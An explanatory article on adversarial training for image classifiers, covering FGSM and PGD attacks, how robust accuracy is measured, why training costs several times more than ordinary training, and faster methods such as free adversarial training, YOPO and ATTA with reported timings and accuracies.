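# The Computational Cost of Adversarial Training and the Methods That Reduce It

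## What adversarial training is and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training trains a neural network, most often an image classifier, to give the right answer even when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input to cause errors. For each training image, the procedure searches for a small change that makes the network misclassify it, then adjusts the network's weights so that the altered image also gets the right label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the first practical form of the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) still describes it as one of the most reliable defences.

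The search is also why the method takes so much computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that one 2017 model, for images only 32 pixels square, took about four days to train on a single GPU. Later work reduced this to minutes. It is harder to say whether the faster-trained models are as good as the slower ones, and the answer depends on exactly what the search computes and how researchers test the result.

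### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly changed so that a model misclassifies it. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the best-known case, from Goodfellow and colleagues. A network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With a faint, carefully computed pattern added, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a human. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

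Such files store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most papers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so that one level becomes 1/255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attack may make to any single value. With ε = 8/255 each value may move up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the full range: a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. (Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8, or round it to 0.031.)

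The budget limits the change to each value but not the total change, so an attack may shift every value in the image by the full eight levels. This is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm. Shifts too small to notice individually add up across the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the effect for a single linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by εmn. For 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight size.

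### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst allowed version of each training image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem, which for a finite training set reads:

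min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

θ is the set of all the network's weights, xᵢ is the i-th training image and yᵢ is its correct label. The perturbation δᵢ has one number for each pixel value, and ‖δᵢ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among them. L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. If the inner maximum is small for some image, the loss is small for every perturbation inside the budget, and no permitted attack on that image can succeed.

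Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. The loss is not concave in δ and has many separate peaks, so a method that climbs uphill stops at one that may not be the highest. Exhaustive search is also infeasible, because trying only the two extreme settings of each value in a 32-by-32 color image would take 2³⁰⁷² trials.

Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that an approximation is good enough. For individual test images, they started uphill searches from 100,000 random points within each image's budget. The searches ended at peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than theirs, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

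The outer step holds the perturbation δ fixed and updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed image. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

### FGSM: one step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues replaces the inner problem with an easier one and solves that exactly. Near the image x, a straight-line approximation to the loss is

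L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ

where gⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the j-th pixel value. The first term does not depend on δ, so only the sum matters. Because the budget caps each δⱼ on its own, the attack can maximise each product gⱼδⱼ separately, and the largest value, ε|gⱼ|, comes from moving the full distance ε in the direction of gⱼ's sign. Hence

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

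The perturbation depends only on the sign of the gradient, not its size. One pass, meaning one forward and one backward computation through the network, gives all the signs. For logistic regression, where the model's score is a linear function of the input, the resulting perturbation is the true worst case.

For a deep network, FGSM gives only an approximate worst-case perturbation, and the quality of the approximation depends on how close to linear the loss is over a distance of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are nearly linear and that this explains why adversarial examples exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the assumption and contradicted it. The networks in that experiment were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions. FGSM often works anyway, but it takes its full step in a direction where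 the linear approximation is poor.

### PGD-K: several smaller steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Shafahi and colleagues write PGD-K for the version with K steps. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image x + δ.
3. Move every entry of δ by a fixed step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
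4. Clip any entry that has left the interval from −ε to ε back to the nearer end, and keep the pixel itself between 0 and 1.
5. Return to step 2 until K steps are complete.

Each update is δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε), where the clipping is the "projection" in projected gradient descent. Because δ starts at a random value, the search covers a different region around an image each time the image appears in training. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

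A single pixel value shows how the two attacks can part ways. Suppose that the value is 100, that ε is eight levels, and that the gradient at the unmodified image is positive. FGSM adds 8 and stops at 108. Let PGD-7 begin at a random offset of +5, with steps of two levels, and let the gradient turn negative after the second step:

| Step | Sign of gradient | Offset before clipping | Offset after clipping | Pixel value |
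|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | +5 | 105 |
| 1 | + | +7 | +7 | 107 |
| 2 | + | +9 | +8 | 108 |
| 3 | − | +6 | +6 | 106 |
| 4 | − | +4 | +4 | 104 |
| 5 | − | +2 | +2 | 102 |
| 6 | − | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 7 | − | −2 | −2 | 98 |

The sign can flip because the other 3,071 values also change, and the best direction for one value depends on the others. FGSM cannot correct its initial direction. Both attacks must also stay within the valid pixel range, so a value that starts at 250 cannot rise above 255.

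### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the choice of attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack alters the images within a set budget. Shafahi and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of ε = 8/255. An ordinary network scored 95.01% clean and 0.00% under PGD-20. A network trained with PGD-7 scored 87.25% clean and 45.84% under the same attack.

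That loss of clean accuracy is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that their clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on the harder CIFAR-100, both at 8/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, a very large network, reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

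A robust accuracy figure means little without the name of the attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, with the same weights and perturbation budget each time. When one attack fails on an image, a better one might still find an adversarial example. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

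Running PGD for more steps and from more starting points makes the test stronger. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, tested their models with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. With restarts, an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every restart.

More attack steps do not help when a model has gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines gradient masking as when a model's gradient at an image does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

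In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They listed several signs of masking, including a single-step attack that does more damage than an iterative one, which should not happen if the gradients are sound. Another is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. They concluded that PGD-based adversarial training does not depend on masking.

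Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced other failures to PGD itself. Because its step size is fixed, the loss often reaches a plateau and stays there, however many steps follow. The cross-entropy loss can also stall PGD, because when a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one defence, they could undo much of this rounding problem by dividing the network's raw output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions.

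AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not change when the raw scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

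Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than ten points in 13 of them. The drops were fairly small for adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model and from 46.06% to 43.21% for Wong and colleagues'. One defence of another type classified 89.48% of images correctly under the cross-entropy attack alone, but 0.00% under the full set of attacks.

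The gap persists in recent work. Pan and Yao trained a network with PGD and measured its accuracy at 48.35% under PGD-10, 46.31% under PGD-50 and 44.33% under AutoAttack. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. In their results, a fast method called LIET scores higher than PGD training with weight averaging (evaluating a running average of the weights) under PGD-10, at 56.69% to 55.05%, but lower under AutoAttack, at 49.99% to 50.49%. Differences between training methods are often as small as this half-point gap under AutoAttack.

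AutoAttack is still the usual test; *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it for every entry but also invites adaptive attacks (attacks designed against one particular defence), especially where AutoAttack may overestimate robustness. An attack's effectiveness can also depend on the software library that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result from any tested attack. Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting attack inside AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another.

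### The datasets and networks

Four image collections supply nearly all the measurements in this field.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size in pixels | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 100,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | usually cropped to 224 × 224 | about 1.28 million |

The usual perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is 8/255. On ImageNet, researchers use smaller budgets, mostly 2/255 or 4/255, so ImageNet and CIFAR figures are not measured under the same attack.

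The networks are mostly residual networks, or ResNets, in which shortcut connections add a block's input to its output. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and about 11 million weights. Pan and Yao use it for both CIFAR sets, and use a close variant, PreActResNet-18, for Tiny-ImageNet. ResNet-50, with 50 layers and about 25 million weights, is the common choice for ImageNet. A WideResNet has many more filters in each layer and is named for its depth and widening factor, in that order. The WideResNet-32-10 that Shafahi and colleagues used has 32 layers, ten times the standard width and about 46 million weights. Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks reach a lower adversarial loss, but each pass through a wider network takes longer.

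## Why adversarial training takes several times longer than ordinary training

The time that a training run takes is the product of four numbers:

training time = epochs × batches per epoch × passes per batch × seconds per pass

An epoch is one trip through the whole training set. The computer processes the images in batches, often of 128, and updates the weights after each batch. Ordinary training makes one pass through the network per batch, and adversarial training makes additional passes to compute the attack.

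In their benchmark, Pan and Yao train a ResNet-18 on 49,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs of 383 batches each. With a one-step attack, each batch needs two passes, so the run has about 76,600 passes. It took 1,996 seconds, or 26 milliseconds per pass. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the same kind of training took 10.0 seconds per epoch on an NVIDIA A100, about half of Pan and Yao's time per epoch. Times from different machines are therefore hard to compare, and ratios measured on one machine are more informative.

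Each shortcut lowers one of the factors. A shorter schedule has fewer epochs. Reusing gradients or attacking with a single step reduces the passes per batch, while half-precision arithmetic and smaller images reduce the seconds per pass. Using larger batches saves less time, because there are fewer of them but each takes longer. The factors multiply, so halving the epochs and cutting the passes per batch to a quarter reduces the training time to an eighth.

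### Counting the passes

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all the extra computation in adversarial training to the K image gradients of PGD-K. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that each of these gradients takes about as much computation as the gradient for a weight update. With K attack steps and one update, PGD-K makes K + 1 passes where ordinary training makes one, so PGD-7 should take 8 times as long. The PGD-2 and PGD-10 baselines in *SORA* (2026) should take 3 and 11 times as long.

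This count is slightly too high, because an attack step does not need everything that a full pass computes. Consider one layer of the network. Let A hold the layer's inputs for the whole batch, W its weights, and G the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. A full pass computes three matrix products:

- AW, the layer's output, in the forward direction;
- GWᵀ, which carries the gradient back to the layer below;
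- AᵀG, the gradient with respect to the layer's own weights.

All three take the same number of multiplications, so each can count as one unit of work. An attack step has to carry the gradient all the way back to the image, but it leaves the weights alone and has no use for AᵀG. It costs two units and the final weight update costs three. Relative to ordinary training, the work is

(2K + 3) / 3

which gives 5.7 for K = 7, instead of 8. As K grows, the saving approaches one third. The formula covers only the large matrix products. It leaves out loading and cropping the images, normalising the activations, and moving data between processors.

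### Whether real programs skip the weight gradients

A program gets this saving only if its attack loop avoids computing the weight gradients, and public implementations differ in whether they do so. The GitHub file *pgd attack*, which derives from Mądry and colleagues' original TensorFlow code, differentiates the loss only with respect to the input image. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, does the same with `autograd.grad`.

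PyTorch also has a more familiar command, .backward(), which computes gradients for every tensor that has gradient tracking switched on, including all the weights during training. A programmer who uses it inside the attack gets the image gradient along with a full set of weight gradients that the program must clear before the real update. A user on the PyTorch forum ran into this while writing FGSM training, in the thread *Custom loss function with a gradient operation*, and was told that autograd.grad does not accumulate gradients in the same way. The wasteful version gives the same perturbations, so the waste can be seen in timings but not in accuracy figures.

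Shafahi and colleagues timed ordinary and PGD training of the same WideResNet on both CIFAR sets:

| Run | Ordinary (min) | Adversarial (min) | Measured ratio | K + 1 | (2K + 3)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-7 | 780 | 5,418 | 6.9 | 8 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-2 | 811 | 2,053 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-7 | 811 | 5,157 | 6.4 | 8 | 5.7 |

Every measured ratio falls between the two formulas. The CIFAR-100 times also lie almost exactly on a straight line, 811 minutes plus 621 minutes for each attack step. One step took 77% as long as an ordinary pass, compared with 67% by the refined count and 100% by the simple count. This fits the code used for these runs, Mądry and colleagues' program, which skips the weight gradients. The remaining ten points may come from the way the program applies each step. In another copy of the attack file, also titled *pgd attack*, the sign step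 and the clipping happen in NumPy, outside TensorFlow, so on a GPU machine the images travel to the main processor and back at every step.

Wong and colleagues measured a different pattern with their own PyTorch code. An epoch took 13.08 seconds with free adversarial training (one pass per batch), 25.36 seconds with a one-step attack (two passes) and 104.94 seconds with PGD-7 (eight passes). That is 13.1, 12.7 and 13.1 seconds per pass, so an attack step took about as long as a full training pass. Their attack loop probably computed weight gradients and threw them away. If so, skipping them could have cut the PGD-7 epoch to about 74 seconds and the one-step epoch to about 22.

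They also ran the two older TensorFlow programs on their own GPU. PGD-7 took 1,456.22 seconds per epoch and free training took 197.77, a ratio of 7.4, which falls between the predictions of the two formulas. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), which adapts already trained networks to new datasets, reports that PGD-7 takes on average 4.0 times as long as FGSM. This matches the simple count of eight passes against two, while the refined count would give 3.4.

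The actual ratio can exceed both formulas. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues took 10,435 minutes to train with PGD-2 and 3,016 minutes with free training, which does about as much computation as ordinary training. The ratio is 3.46, higher than even the simple count of 3.

### The slowdown on current hardware

The most recent direct measurement comes from Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on an NVIDIA L40S, with and without PGD-10, and averaged three runs of each:

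| Dataset | Ordinary (min) | PGD-10 (min) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.25 | 18.73 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.07 | 36.63 | 4.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64.68 | 230.21 | 3.6 |

For K = 10 the formulas give 11 and 7.7, and all three ratios are well below both. The reason may be that some work, such as reading and augmenting images, does not grow with the number of attack steps. This work takes up a larger share of an ordinary run than of an adversarial one, which lowers the ratio. On Tiny-ImageNet, ten attack steps added 165.5 minutes. If each step takes two units of work, one unit takes about 8.3 minutes, and an ordinary run of three units should need about 25. It took almost 65, which would leave roughly 40 minutes for everything else.

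A ratio of this kind can be low because the GPU stood idle for much of the ordinary run, even if the attack still takes a lot of computation. Work on language models shows the same gap between counted operations and measured time. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), a training method that needs fewer operations cut the measured time by 31.8% on one model, almost exactly as its operation count implied, but by only 12.7% on another, less than the count implied. The paper attributes the shortfall to fixed overheads such as synchronisation, memory operations and launching GPU programs.

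In Asante and colleagues' results, the baseline runs took at least about twice as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same number of images at the same size and should take about equally long to train on. Their method, which attacks only a fifth of each batch, took 16 minutes on both, so the baseline runs probably differed in length or in some other setting. The ratios are still usable if the ordinary and adversarial runs on each dataset shared their settings, but the differences between datasets deserve little weight.

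*Ignition Phase* (2025) replaces the first 20 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones, which shortened the run by about 17%. This implies that an ordinary epoch takes about 15% as long as an adversarial one, a slowdown of six or seven times. Together, the measurements indicate that a current multi-step run takes roughly four to seven times as long as an ordinary run of the same network, and possibly eight or more times as long if the code is inefficient or the GPU is always busy.

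### Why the steps run one after another

A GPU is fast because it does many calculations at once, and it can process all the images of a batch side by side. It cannot do the same with the steps of an attack. Step 2 of PGD needs the gradient at the point where step 1 ended, and nobody knows that point until step 1 is complete. The weight update has to wait for the last step. The next batch must then wait for the update, because its attack should target the network as it now is. PGD-7 is thus a chain of eight passes for every batch, however many processors are available. (Random restarts, by contrast, are independent of one another and can run in parallel.)

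Adding GPUs can still shorten every pass in the chain, because each GPU can take a share of the batch. The total computation stays the same, and this speedup works only while the batch is large enough to keep all the GPUs busy.

Extra attack steps take more time and electricity, but they don't require a GPU with more memory. During the forward pass, the GPU stores every layer's output for use in the backward pass, and these stored values take up much of the memory used in training. The program can discard them once it has computed the gradient for an attack step. Only the perturbation carries over to the next step, and for 128 CIFAR images at 32 bits per value, it takes up about 1.6 megabytes. Pan and Yao measured the same peak of 1.39 GB on CIFAR-10 for one-step training and for PGD training with weight averaging, although the PGD run took 3.5 times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, both peaked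 at 4.56 GB.

### Larger networks and more data

The slowdown ratios compare two runs of the same network on the same images, but a robust model usually also needs a larger network than an ordinary classifier does. Mądry and colleagues explained that the network has to classify everything within ε of each image correctly, which they argued requires a more complicated boundary than separating only the images themselves.

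Each pass takes longer in a larger network. Shafahi and colleagues compared three ResNets on ImageNet, using free training with ε = 4/255. ResNet-101 took 1.7 times as long to train as ResNet-50, and ResNet-152 took 2.4 times as long. Robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 31.8% for ResNet-50, 34.3% for ResNet-101 and 36.0% for ResNet-152. The slowdown from network size multiplies the slowdown from the attack, so by the simple count, a ResNet-152 trained with PGD-10 would take about 26 times as long as a ResNet-50 trained ordinarily.

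Larger training sets increase the number of batches. Adversarially trained networks are prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones, and adding images reduces the problem. Pan and Yao point out that the leading models now rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. One pass through 100 million images covers as many images as 2,000 epochs of CIFAR-10, and each image needs its own attack. Pan and Yao also warn that such large synthetic sets can blur the distinction between training and test data and inflate the scores, so some of the resulting robustness may not be real.

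### The first ImageNet runs

Training on ImageNet is slow for all of these reasons. It has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each cropped image has 49 times as many pixels. Before 2019, only a few groups had tried to train a robust model on it with a multi-step attack. Shafahi and colleagues describe two of these attempts, both of which used targeted attacks. A targeted attack pushes the network towards one particular wrong label, whereas an ordinary untargeted attack accepts any wrong label.

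Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow used 53 NVIDIA P100 GPUs in their 2018 work on adversarial logit pairing. They trained their baseline model against ten-step attacks, which took 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. The model classified 3.1% of images correctly under a 20-step targeted attack with ε = 16/255, at least four times the perturbation limits now usual on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues used 128 V100 GPUs in a 2019 paper on feature denoising. They trained against 30-step attacks, which took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training, with batches of 4,096 images (32 per GPU). Their ResNet-101 classified 35.8% of images correctly under targeted attacks of many steps.

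Xie and colleagues could not have trained their ResNet-101 on a single workstation in a reasonable time. Shafahi and colleagues took about 50 hours to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four P100s, using their "free" method, which requires roughly as much computation as ordinary training. With 31 times as much computation, the same machine would need about 65 days for the ResNet-50 and about 110 days for the ResNet-101.

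Researchers have since reduced the number of steps. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses ten-step PGD on the CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet it uses two steps for 50 epochs to balance computation against training stability. Two steps require 3 passes per batch, compared with the 31 that Xie and colleagues used.

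## Reusing gradients instead of computing new ones

PGD-7 makes eight passes for every batch, and seven of them are used only for the attack. In 2019, several groups tried to get more out of each pass. One used the same pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, another ran most of the attack inside the network's first layer, and others started each attack from a perturbation they had already computed.

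### Two gradients from one backward pass

In ordinary training, the backward pass carries the gradient from the loss down to the first layer to compute the gradients for every layer's weights. It stops before the image because training doesn't change the image. Continuing to the image takes one more matrix product, while a training step in an 18-layer network already needs more than fifty. A program that has the weight gradients can therefore get the image gradient with very little extra computation.

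PGD training finishes the perturbation first and then updates the weights on the finished version. If one backward pass supplies both gradients, the two updates happen together:

θ_new = θ − τ · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

δ_new = clip(δ + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

where τ is the learning rate. Both right-hand sides use the old θ and the old δ. The weights thus learn from the perturbation as it stood before the latest attack step, and the new perturbation targets weights that have just changed. The mismatch is small as long as each weight update is small.

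When the attack and the weight update share a backward pass, the attack has to raise the same loss that training lowers. This rules out targeted attacks, which use the loss for a chosen wrong label. Each pass also gives only one attack step, so training that uses each batch only once would never include a multi-step attack.

### Free adversarial training, line by line

Shafahi and colleagues got around the one-step limit by training on the same batch m times in a row. Their method, free adversarial training, runs as follows:

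1. Set every entry of δ to zero, once, at the start of training.
2. Take the next batch of images and keep the δ left over from the previous batch.
3. Make one pass at x + δ and compute both gradients.
4. Update the weights with the average weight gradient over the batch.
5. Move every entry of δ by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip it to the interval from −ε to ε.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the batch has had m passes, then return to step 2.
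7. Stop after N/m trips through the training set, where N is the number of epochs in an ordinary run.

Dividing by m in the last step keeps the total at N passes per batch, the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, eight passes produce eight weight updates and eight attack steps, while PGD-7 uses eight passes for one weight update and seven attack steps. The drawback is that training returns to each image less often. In a run of 200 nominal epochs, the network trains on each image on 25 separate occasions, with eight consecutive passes each time.

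The step size in line 5 makes the search coarse. An entry that starts at 0 moves to +ε or −ε. From +ε it either stays, because of the clipping, or returns to 0. It can only be −ε, 0 or +ε, whereas PGD with steps of ε/4 can stop in between. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) objected to free training for this reason in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*. Iterative attacks still fooled a network they had trained with it on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their budget was 0.3 of the full pixel range, almost ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so each full step was also far larger.

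Line 2 gives each image in a new batch the perturbation computed for an unrelated image at the same position in the previous batch. Wong and colleagues saw little reason why this should be a good starting point, and tested it in single-step training on CIFAR-10. Under PGD-50 with ten restarts, models had 0.00% robust accuracy when trained from a zero start, 42.37% from an inherited start and 44.01% from a random start. The inherited perturbation was useful because it was not zero, and random noise worked slightly better.

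### What the repeats gain and cost

Shafahi and colleagues trained the same WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with four values of m. The robust accuracies below are against PGD-20 with ten random restarts, at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 |
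| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 45.94% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |

With eight repeats (m = 8), free training matched the robustness of PGD-7 training in about a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Over five runs, robust accuracy under a slightly stronger attack with 20 restarts had a standard deviation of only 0.19 points. Increasing the number of repeats to ten lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

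Some of the loss in clean accuracy is typical of robust training, but repeating batches also contributes. A network that trains on the same 128 images several times in a row may fit them too closely or forget what it learned from earlier batches. To measure this effect separately, Shafahi and colleagues also repeated batches in ordinary training, without an attack. Clean accuracy fell slightly for small m and sharply for large m, but even at m = 16 it stayed above the 87.25% that PGD-7 training reaches.

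On CIFAR-100, free training with m = 8 gave higher accuracy than PGD-7 training on both clean images (62.13% against 59.87%) and images attacked with PGD-20 (25.88% against 22.76%). This is surprising because free training uses a cruder attack. One possible reason is that the PGD-trained network overfits its training images. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) compared the two methods over similar numbers of iterations in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, and their experiments suggest that free training can leave a smaller gap between training and test performance.

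### YOPO: running the attack in the first layer

Free training still needs a full pass for every attack step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, published at about the same time, avoided most of these passes with a method called YOPO. It relies on the fact that the perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. Call that layer f₀ and the rest of the network g, so that the output is g(f₀(x + δ)). By the chain rule, the image gradient is a product of two factors:

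∇_δ L = p · ∇_δ f₀(x + δ)

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p requires a pass through all the layers, but the other factor involves only one layer and takes very little compute. YOPO computes p once and holds it constant for several attack steps.

The version called YOPO-m-n handles each batch like this:

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ for each image.
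2. Make a full pass at x + δ to obtain p.
3. With p frozen, update δ n times using only the first layer, and keep it within the budget.
4. Add the weight gradient for the perturbed batch to a running total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been m rounds, then update the weights once with the total.

YOPO-5-3 therefore takes 15 attack steps with five full passes, while PGD-10 takes ten steps with eleven. Zhang and colleagues derived the method from optimal control theory by treating training as a game between the weights and the perturbation. In their theorem, the condition that the best perturbation must satisfy contains only the first layer's weights. The other layers still affect the perturbation through p, which depends on every layer and changes whenever δ does. The frozen value of p soon goes out of date, so YOPO needs several rounds.

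The extra steps may also be less useful than they appear. If the first layer is a plain convolution, as it is in many ResNets, f₀ is linear and its derivative is the same everywhere. With p frozen, all n updates then point in the same direction, and three steps of 2/255 amount to one step of 6/255. YOPO then comes close to free training with a smaller step. Zhang and colleagues describe free training with m repeats as essentially YOPO-m-1. The main difference they name is that YOPO updates the weights only at the end of the batch. They chose this because of momentum, the running average of past gradients that most training programs use. They warn that overfitting becomes a serious problem if momentum builds up over several versions of the same images.

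They trained a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it with PGD-20:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 finished training 5.7 times faster than PGD-10, but the first-layer trick accounts for a factor of only 2.2. PGD-10 took about 25.8 minutes per epoch and YOPO-5-3 about 11.9, which matches the ratio of eleven passes to five. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from the shorter schedule, since the PGD models trained for 105 epochs and the YOPO models for 40. Zhang and colleagues argue that YOPO converges in fewer epochs because it learns from every intermediate perturbation, but their tables don't include a 40-epoch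 PGD run that would test this.

The YOPO experiments with TRADES, a training loss that penalises the network for predicting differently on an image and its perturbed copy, give a cleaner comparison because every run lasted 105 epochs. YOPO-3-4 took 259 minutes, while the ten-step baseline took 633, about 2.4 times as long. YOPO also scored slightly higher on both clean and robust accuracy.

YOPO's small robustness advantage over free training in the table is probably due to differences in settings. Shafahi and colleagues later ran free training with m = 10 and the same network and batch size as YOPO, and it reached 48.03% robust accuracy, compared with 47.98% for YOPO-5-3.

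### Keeping perturbations from one epoch to the next

Free training passes a perturbation to a different image. A more natural choice is to save it and reuse it on the same image in the next epoch. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) first checked whether old perturbations still work. They attacked the networks saved at the three preceding epochs and tested the resulting perturbations on the current network. They measured transfer by errors and by loss, and all scores were above 0.93, where 1 means equal damage to both networks. Networks trained separately from other random seeds gave lower scores.

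An attack can therefore build up over many epochs. On CIFAR-10, an attack that took one step per epoch for ten epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh PGD-12 attack. Zheng and colleagues call training with these attacks ATTA, and ATTA-k takes k steps per epoch.

Two problems make saved perturbations harder to reuse. First, training programs randomly shift and flip each image every time they load it, so a saved perturbation no longer lines up with the image. ATTA stores the perturbation on a padded copy of the image, applies the same shift and flip to both, and reverses them after the attack. With this correction, ATTA-1 had a robust accuracy of 50.96% under PGD-20, compared with 42.55% when it reused perturbations without realigning them and 41.64% without the random shifts and flips. Second, the weights change quickly early in training, which makes early perturbations useless later. On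 CIFAR-10, ATTA discards all perturbations every ten epochs and starts again.

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on one RTX 2080 Ti:

| Training | Time (min) | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 2,027 | 47.07% | 87.49% |
| Free, m = 8 | 640 | 47.68% | 85.54% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 335 | 48.24% | 86.43% |
| ATTA-1 | 134 | 50.96% | 85.71% |
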